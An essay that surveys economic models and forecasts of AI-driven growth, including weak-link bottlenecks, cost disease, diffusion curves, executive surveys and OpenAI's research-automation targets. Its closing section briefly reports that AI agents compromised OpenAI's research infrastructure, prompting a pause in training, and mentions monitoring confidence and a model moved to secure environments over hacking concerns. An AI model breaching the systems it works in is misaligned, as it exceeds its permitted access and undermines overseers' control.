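Many economists are not surprised that productivity is still growing at close to its usual rate despite heavy investment in AI. They expect AI to become very capable but raise national output slowly, because output also depends on work that AI does not improve.

Charles Jones calls work in slow sectors the "weak links" of the economy, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. People now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive, as Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Michael Kremer made a similar argument in 1993, which he named after the rubber O-ring whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

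### What infinite productivity is worth

Suppose a journey takes half an hour by train and half an hour on foot. If the train became infinitely fast, the journey would still take half an hour, so a traveller could make only twice as many trips. Similarly, when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, infinite productivity in tasks worth half of output would only double output. Software is about 2% of American output, so making it infinitely productive would raise output by about 2%.

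More generally, if those tasks make up a share *s* of output and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive this formula and prefer an elasticity of 0.3.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of output) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
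| All office and other cognitive work (a third) | +19% | +50% | 3.4 times |
| Half of output | +35% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% of output | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The elasticity of substitution between tasks matters little for software but enormously for large-scale automation. Economists do not know its value well, and published estimates range from below one to above one. If it is one or above, infinite productivity in any task would make output infinite.

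The formula also holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so the people and machines that used to do the automated work stay idle. If they could all move to the remaining tasks and be equally useful there, automating half of output at an elasticity of 0.5 would quadruple output instead of doubling it. Automating cognitive work at an elasticity of 0.3 would raise output by 78% instead of 19%. Many office workers could not easily become electricians, so the true gain in each case probably lies between the two figures.

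### Growth that explodes slowly

These calculations treat automation as a single event. Jones and Tonetti also model it as a process lasting decades. In their model, companies give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. When a company switches a task from people to machines, the two cost the same, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes later, as machines get better at the task faster than people would have.

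Jones and Tonetti estimate that this advantage of machines has been at least 3 percentage points a year in every industry they studied. If American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their later growth in total factor productivity. The estimate relies on ChatGPT's lists of the tasks in each industry and its judgments of how far companies had automated them in different years. If automation was half as fast as those judgments imply, the minimum advantage across private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

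They then simulate the future. Automation produces ideas, and ideas make more automation worthwhile, so growth accelerates.

| | Machines improve as in business generally | All machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of machines over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start of the simulation | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
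| Infinite output | Not this century | Around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

In the slower case, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been without any acceleration. Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers may change, and an earlier version gave 19%. The faster case starts from a growth rate about twice the long-run American trend, so its explosion is better described as coming 40 years after all machines begin to improve as fast as computers have, a change nobody has yet observed.

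The slower case supports steady growth less than it appears to. Jones and Tonetti summarize the strength of the feedback in one number, and growth explodes if that number is above one. It is 0.95 in the slower case and 2.06 in the faster one. At 0.95, with population growing 1% a year, growth heads for 0.95 × 1%/(1 − 0.95), or 19% a year, but takes a very long time to get there. At 0.9, it would head for only 9%. The data are far too rough to distinguish 0.95 from 0.9, or from 1.05, where growth would explode.

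Long-run growth depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. If machines can do every task, growth explodes. In the slower case, the two paths look the same for the next 75 years.

### Cost disease

Weak links also change how people spend their money. When one industry improves quickly, its products get cheaper, and people spend a growing share of their income on things that don't, such as nursing or live music. Economists call this cost disease, a term that comes from William Baumol's work on why concerts and schools keep getting more expensive.

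Suppose that productivity rises 20% a year in one half of the economy and 1% a year in the other, that workers can move freely between the two halves, and that the elasticity of substitution between their outputs is 0.5. These numbers are invented.

| Year | Share of spending on the fast half | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.5% |
| 10 | 30% | 6.6% |
| 20 | 15% | 3.9% |
| 30 | 7% | 2.3% |

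The fast industries keep growing at the same pace, but they contribute less and less to total growth. With an elasticity of 2, they would contribute more and more, and total growth would rise towards 20%. Computing has so far followed the pattern in the table. In a talk in May, Jones showed that although computers are now everywhere, their prices fell so fast that computing's share of American output has stayed below 5% since the 1980s.

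Some slow sectors may stay slow because customers want a person to do the work. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will probably do for decades include teaching kindergarten, playing professional sport and helping a confused patient with dementia through the night. Better AI would not remove this limit if customers are paying for human company.

Physical capital also takes time to build. Suppose AI doubled the supply of labour overnight in an economy where capital has an exponent of 0.4. Output would rise 52%, and would double only once the stock of machines and buildings had doubled too. If people invest 20% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year and the capital stock starts at two and a half years' output, doubling the stock takes about 15 years. If they invest 40%, it takes about five. A profitable enough boom could therefore shorten the delay a good deal by giving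 people a reason to invest more.

Laws and habits can slow automation even where the technology works. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which were still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a race for them in 2005. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) adds that companies and governments have to reorganise before they can use AI well, and that AI can't create more land.

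### The case for 4 to 5%

Some people in the AI industry expect much faster growth. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has spoken of 10 to 15% a year, and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30% or more. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) argue that 4 to 5% is a much more reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, though they think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening.

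They suggest that people first ask how much richer they expect to be in 15 years, then work out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of 4.7% a year, more than double the recent American rate. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. If growth stays low for the first few years, it has to be even higher later to reach the same level.

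The exercise helps catch careless forecasts, but it isn't evidence against fast growth. People who have lived with 2% growth will find a tenfold increase hard to imagine whether or not AI makes it possible.

The economic argument is that double-digit growth needs five things to be true at once:

- AI automates work quickly in the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, and not mainly on human contact, messy jobs or scarce materials.
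- Somebody can buy the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.
- Cyberattacks that use AI do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

Moll and Imas accept that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion with innocuous-looking numbers, but they think these conditions are unlikely to all hold at once. In several of the growth models described earlier, growth becomes very fast once machines can do all the work of production, even if technology does not improve. The last condition is therefore not strictly necessary, and the argument depends mostly on the first two.

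Moll and Imas have also bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. Growth of 12% would be low enough for them to win the bet, but it would still mean their figure of 4 to 5% was wrong.

### Replies to the bottleneck argument

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reviewed nine objections to explosive growth, which they define as world output rising 30% above its previous peak within a year. They found none decisive. They thought many of the objections relied on a bottleneck, with no estimate of how much growth it would still allow. They took regulation more seriously, but thought it would have to be global and lasting to prevent explosive growth, because countries and companies have strong reasons to use AI and the cost of training it keeps falling.

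On the supply of capital they did a calculation of their own. Suppose AI can do everything a worker does, and technology does not improve at all. Growth then exceeds 30% a year if the cost of an AI worker is below

$150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

Erdil and Besiroglu use estimates of the brain's computing power and the price of chips to put the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000. At that cost, people would have to save about 20% of output, which is an ordinary rate. If an AI worker cost $50,000, they would have to save 46%. Delays of a few years in building the machines lower the growth rate only a little.

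They also considered inputs in fixed supply, such as land. If the return to research is 0.32, as Bloom and colleagues estimated, growth still accelerates when the inputs people can produce have a combined exponent above 0.68. Land and other fixed inputs could therefore account for almost a third of production without preventing an explosion.

Both calculations assume AI that can replace people at essentially every task, and Jones, Moll and Imas doubt that such AI will come soon. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about 50%. Epoch AI, where both men worked, later ran its *GATE* model with added obstacles and concluded in *AI and explosive growth redux* that explosive growth may occur in more scenarios than it had expected.

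### How fast automation has to be

Davidson and colleagues found that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's model gives a way to estimate how fast that is. As long as the division of income between capital and labour is stable,

growth per person = rate at which people improve + *x*/(1 − σ)

where *x* is the percentage by which the share of tasks left to people shrinks each year. Growth comes from *x* because, as in the model by Aghion and colleagues, the same workforce concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks. The table uses their figure of 0.5% for the rate at which people improve.

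| Yearly fall in the share of tasks left to people (*x*) | Time for that share to halve | Growth if σ = 0.3 | Growth if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (American business since 1950) | 41 years | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| 4% (the computer industry) | 17 years | 6.2% | 8.5% |
| 7% | 10 years | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 29% | 40% |

(The first row is above the growth America actually had because the formula leaves out other influences on productivity, which Jones and Tonetti find were slightly negative.)

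By their estimate, people did 67% of tasks in 1950 and 19% in 2023. Double-digit growth would require that share to halve about every ten years or faster, and 30% growth would require it to halve every three and a half years. Growth stays constant if the share keeps halving at the same pace, so an explosion requires the pace to keep rising.

For that to happen, AI would have to move beyond office work, which would require capable and cheap robots. Companies would have to adopt the machines about as quickly as engineers improve them. The supply of chips, electricity and factories would also have to keep up, or the automated tasks would become the new weak links. And every essential group of tasks would eventually have to be automated.

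The last requirement applies only to an explosion that continues. If machines became infinitely good at 95% of the economy and never took over the rest, output would still rise 3.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.3. Spread over 20 years, that is growth of 6.6% a year, above Moll and Imas's baseline.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about speed. In the fastest scenario Jones considers, growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects at least 30% by then, on the view that automation will come earlier than Jones allows for. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes production bottlenecks.

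### What economists forecast

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. He thought most of the tasks AI could affect were either worth little or beyond what it could do reliably. He was judging the AI of the time, and that judgement is now out of date because agents can finish a day's programming on their own.

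*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, March 2026) reports a survey of economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median forecast in every group was that the American economy would grow 2.5% a year, while official and private forecasts were typically 2% or less. Most economists did not expect a large break with past growth, and their reasons included slow adoption, demographic pressures, policy responses and possible shortages of infrastructure.

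The survey also asked about a "rapid" scenario, in which by 2030 AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching them on cost and reliability, and robots can help in any home or factory. Even then, economists expected growth of 3.5%. They expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050.

Slow adoption and shortages of infrastructure could plausibly hold growth to 3.5% for a few years even in this scenario. They seem less likely to do so for decades, because robots that work as cheaply as people could also build infrastructure. The economists were much less sure of their answers for this scenario than of their main forecasts, and they answered before most of the year's progress in AI. According to Karger and colleagues, experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive.

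### Anthropic's three scenarios

In September Anthropic published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), in which five economists, including Jones and Anton Korinek, present scenarios for 2030. The paper uses an elasticity between tasks of 0.5 and attaches no probabilities to the scenarios. The shares of tasks come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

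| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | Nearly a third |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Unemployment | Almost unchanged | 4.6% | Nearly 12% |

Growth reaches 15% a year in the extreme scenario, and workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Wages in office and professional jobs end up 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other jobs end up 34% higher, since those jobs are now the weak links. When the economists asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI and put the median answers into the model, the result was close to the substantial scenario.

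These figures depend on how easily the economy can add capital. The State of AI reports that when the economists halved their assumption about this, the gain in the extreme scenario fell from 32% to 21.3%, and the average wage ended up 9.2% below its path without AI.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says that recursively self-improving AI would probably drive the extreme scenario, but its model takes AI progress as an input. Faster research adds well under 1% to output per worker by 2030 in all three scenarios, because research still needs physical work. The economists call this a likely lower bound because they left out some of the feedback between research and automation. Korinek also co-wrote, with Davidson, the paper in which a singularity arrives within six years, so the same economist can get very different results depending on whether the model includes that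 feedback.

### AI's effect on output so far

Nobody has cleanly separated AI's effect on output in 2026 from other influences. Output per hour most recently grew only 0.2 percentage points faster than its long-run average, and productivity growth often varies by more than that from year to year. AI could account for none of the difference, all of it, or more than all of it if other factors were holding productivity down. Karger and colleagues found the evidence on jobs mixed as well. One study found that, in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell 13% relative to others, but Danish data showed no strong link between such declines and whether employers had adopted AI.

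National output also leaves out some of the benefits of AI. If a free chatbot replaces a paid service, output can fall even though people are better off. Medical discoveries that lengthen lives would add far more to welfare than to output.

Korinek and colleagues note that AI's muted effects so far are consistent with both a future in which AI never matters much and the early years of a far more dramatic one. In their model, the three scenarios hardly differ until after 2027.

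## Models from management research and business

Anthropic's three scenarios differ partly in how much of the economy's work people do with AI. Management researchers have studied for decades how new products spread, and a few have applied their methods to superintelligence. Their work doesn't help much in predicting whether AI progress will speed up, because it assumes that AI improves without explaining why. It is more useful for understanding adoption, which models of the research loop mostly leave out.

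### Superintelligence as one more high technology

In *Evolution and control of artificial superintelligence (ASI)*, Narain, Swami and colleagues (2019) had no data on superintelligence, so they studied robotics, telecommunications and solar power, which they considered possible forerunners. A diffusion model, which describes how a product spreads among its potential users, fitted the data on all three well. They therefore concluded that superintelligence would spread gradually "like any other high technology", and that there appeared to be no threat of the existential catastrophe Nick Bostrom had warned about.

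They also discussed "hostility" models and predator–prey models, which ecologists use when one population feeds on another. Either might have given a less comforting answer, but they tested only the diffusion model against the three data sets.

On control, they reviewed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots and an initiative by the engineers' association IEEE. They ended with a case study of long-term social experiments and concluded that such measures could prevent any future threat. Those experiments did not involve controlling a superintelligence, so the case study can only illustrate the idea, not test it.

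### How a diffusion curve works

The standard diffusion model dates from 1969 and is the work of Frank Bass. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, review the many versions that have followed. In its basic form,

d*N*/d*t* = (*p* + *q* × *N*/*m*) × (*m* − *N*)

where *N* is the number of companies that have adopted a product and *m* is the number that ever could. The constant *p* measures how readily companies adopt it on their own judgement, and *q* measures how strongly they imitate others. Imitation gets stronger as more companies have the product, but fewer are left to persuade.

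The table shows two invented markets. In the smaller one, *p* is 0.02 and *q* is 0.48. In the larger one, *p* is 0.01 and *q* is 0.42.

| Year | Adopters in a market of 1,000 | Growth rate of that number | Adopters in a market of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 74% a year | 61 |
| 4 | 204 | 46% | 193 |
| 6 | 433 | 30% | 442 |
| 8 | 682 | 16% | 825 |
| 10 | 855 | 7% | 1,257 |
| 15 | 986 | 0.7% | 1,873 |

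The number of adopters follows an S-curve, but its percentage growth rate falls from the start. Dividing the equation by *N* shows why this always happens:

growth rate = *p* × *m*/*N* + (*q* − *p*) − *q* × *N*/*m*

As *N* rises, the first term shrinks and the last one subtracts more. The growth rate therefore falls for all positive values of *p* and *q*, so anyone who fits this curve will forecast a slowdown, whatever the data. In an intelligence explosion, the technology itself improves faster and faster, but *N* only counts its adopters, and *m* caps that count. A researcher could let *m* grow as AI improves, but any explosion would then come from the separate model of that improvement.

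A good fit is also weak evidence about where a curve will end. The two markets in the table are nearly identical for six years, but one ends up twice as large as the other. In *The Bass Diffusion Model does not explain diffusion*, Kumar, Shankar and Momaya call the model one of the most successful in marketing research but deny that it explains why products spread. For example, falling prices could produce the same S-curve without any imitation.

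Diffusion models don't always produce a smooth curve. Roman and Bertolotti's model of how innovations spread through networks, in *Toward a new AI winter?*, produces chaotic cycles of boom and bust. Forecasts also depend on which earlier technologies are used for comparison. *How do new technologies diffuse?*, from the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), finds that newer technologies have spread faster than older ones. A company can start using a language model the same day, without the installation that a robot or a solar panel requires.

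The weakest part of the argument by Narain and colleagues is the inference that a technology is safe if it spreads gradually. Leaded petrol spread gradually and still poisoned people for decades. Bostrom worried about what a single superintelligent system might do, and that danger does not depend on how many companies have bought one.

### What adoption adds

Diffusion models show how slowly a sudden advance can spread through the economy. Suppose a new AI system immediately doubles the output of any company that adopts it, and a thousand companies of equal size adopt it along the first curve in the table. Their total output is 6% higher after two years, 20% after four, 43% after six and 86% after ten. It never grows by as much as 10% in a single year.

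This delay slows the research loop much less, because only the AI company itself has to adopt the technology. Capability could rise enormously while most other companies were still in their second year on the curve. Slow adoption would affect the AI company mainly by leaving it less money for chips. Later improvements might spread faster than the first, since a company that already subscribes to an AI service can get a better model without buying anything new.

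### Strategy for an unknowable future

Other management writers doubt that anyone can forecast the transition. Camillus, Ramanadhan and Ganapathy (2021), in *Strategy in the time of pandemics, climate change and the Kurzweil Singularity*, distinguish disruptions of an industry, which companies have learned to overcome, from disruptions of a whole society. They put pandemics, climate change and the probability of sentient machines in the second group, and write that these create "chaotic ambiguity and unknowable futures".

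They advise companies to use "smart power", a blend of hard and soft power, guided by a lasting sense of the organisation's purpose. They combine this with methods for "wicked problems", problems that people cannot clearly define or permanently solve. They aim to bring the company into harmony with its surroundings so that both the business and society can last.

Despite the title, an unknowable future is closer to Vinge's singularity than to Kurzweil's. The advice may well be sensible, but it isn't specific to AI and would be the same for a pandemic. A company also can't use it to judge whether to prepare for the next two years or the next forty.

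Wagner (2020), in *Strategically managing the artificially intelligent firm*, has more confidence in trends. He expects both data and machine intelligence to grow exponentially. He recommends running a portfolio of experiments and organising work in teams of people and machines, and warns against "exponential growth bias", the tendency to underestimate how quickly growth compounds.

Columbia Business School's *What the Singularity Means for Managers* (2016) presents the views of Bernd Schmitt, a professor of international business, on what the singularity implies for the future of employment. This question concerns the consequences of a singularity, not whether one will happen.

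### What executives report

Surveys of executives are the strongest evidence from business. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, run by three central banks and an Australian university between November 2025 and January 2026. Executives in these panels have forecast their own companies' sales and staffing well in the past.

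| | Past three years | Next three years (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of AI on productivity | +0.29% | +1.4% |
| Executives who see no effect on productivity | 89% | 60% |
| Average effect of AI on employment | About zero | −0.7% |

American executives expected the largest gain in productivity, 2.3%, while those in Germany and Australia expected 0.9%. The overall average is slightly less than half a percentage point a year. That would be welcome in countries where productivity has long grown slowly, but it is far below explosive growth.

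However, the survey could not have detected a forecast of explosive growth. Executives chose from five categories, the highest of which was a gain of more than 5%, which Yotzov and colleagues counted as 7.5%. Even if every executive had expected output per worker to rise tenfold, the average would have been 7.5% over three years. About 12% chose the top category. If they expected gains of 50%, the true average would be about 6.5%. But the 60% who expected no effect were clearly not expecting explosive growth at their own companies.

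The survey also shows that counting adopters can be misleading. The executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, although about 69% of the companies already used it and 75% expected to within three years. On a diffusion curve, AI would seem to have almost finished spreading. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 734 executives, similarly call adoption "widespread but shallow", since most companies just buy subscriptions. They think the measured effect on productivity is small probably because the benefits take time to appear in revenue.

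Executives' estimates have risen since the first survey, in which British companies put AI's contribution to productivity over three years at just under 0.3%. By November 2026 the figure was around 0.5%, according to Bank of England data quoted in *Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026). The Bank calculates that this amounts to 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year since early 2024. Executives know their own companies, but they have no special knowledge of what AI laboratories will release next. The surveys also cannot include companies that do not yet exist, and new companies built around AI could account for much of any sudden change.

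### OpenAI's target dates

AI companies plan for much faster change. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he believed the company would have an AI "research intern" by September 2026. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had met the first target. It defined an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, had told The Information in July that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks.

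OpenAI judged its own success, so its data are more informative than the announcement. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that people worked, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work researchers hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Udinmwen reported that, in the November figures, agents did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models.

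Adoption is uneven even inside OpenAI. At the prices customers pay, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, while each researcher in the top tenth used more than $7,000. If agents multiply what a researcher can achieve, the company could speed up considerably without a better model by getting its other researchers to use agents as heavily as the top tenth.

The second target is much harder. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the planned researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. OpenAI reports "strong progress", but high-level planning is still a minimal part of the work its researchers give to agents. Most of the published evidence is therefore about work suited to an intern, and meeting the first target on time is only weak evidence that the company will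 meet the second.

OpenAI's plans also depend on whether the company trusts its own systems enough to continue, a factor the growth models leave out. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects confidence in monitoring to become an increasingly important bottleneck for AI progress, and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

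Restricting a single model may not slow a company down much, though. In August, OpenAI moved work on its Astra model into more secure environments because the model might be capable of hacking. Over the next week, Astra's computing use fell by 59% in the training work that OpenAI tracked, but researchers used the freed chips for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.
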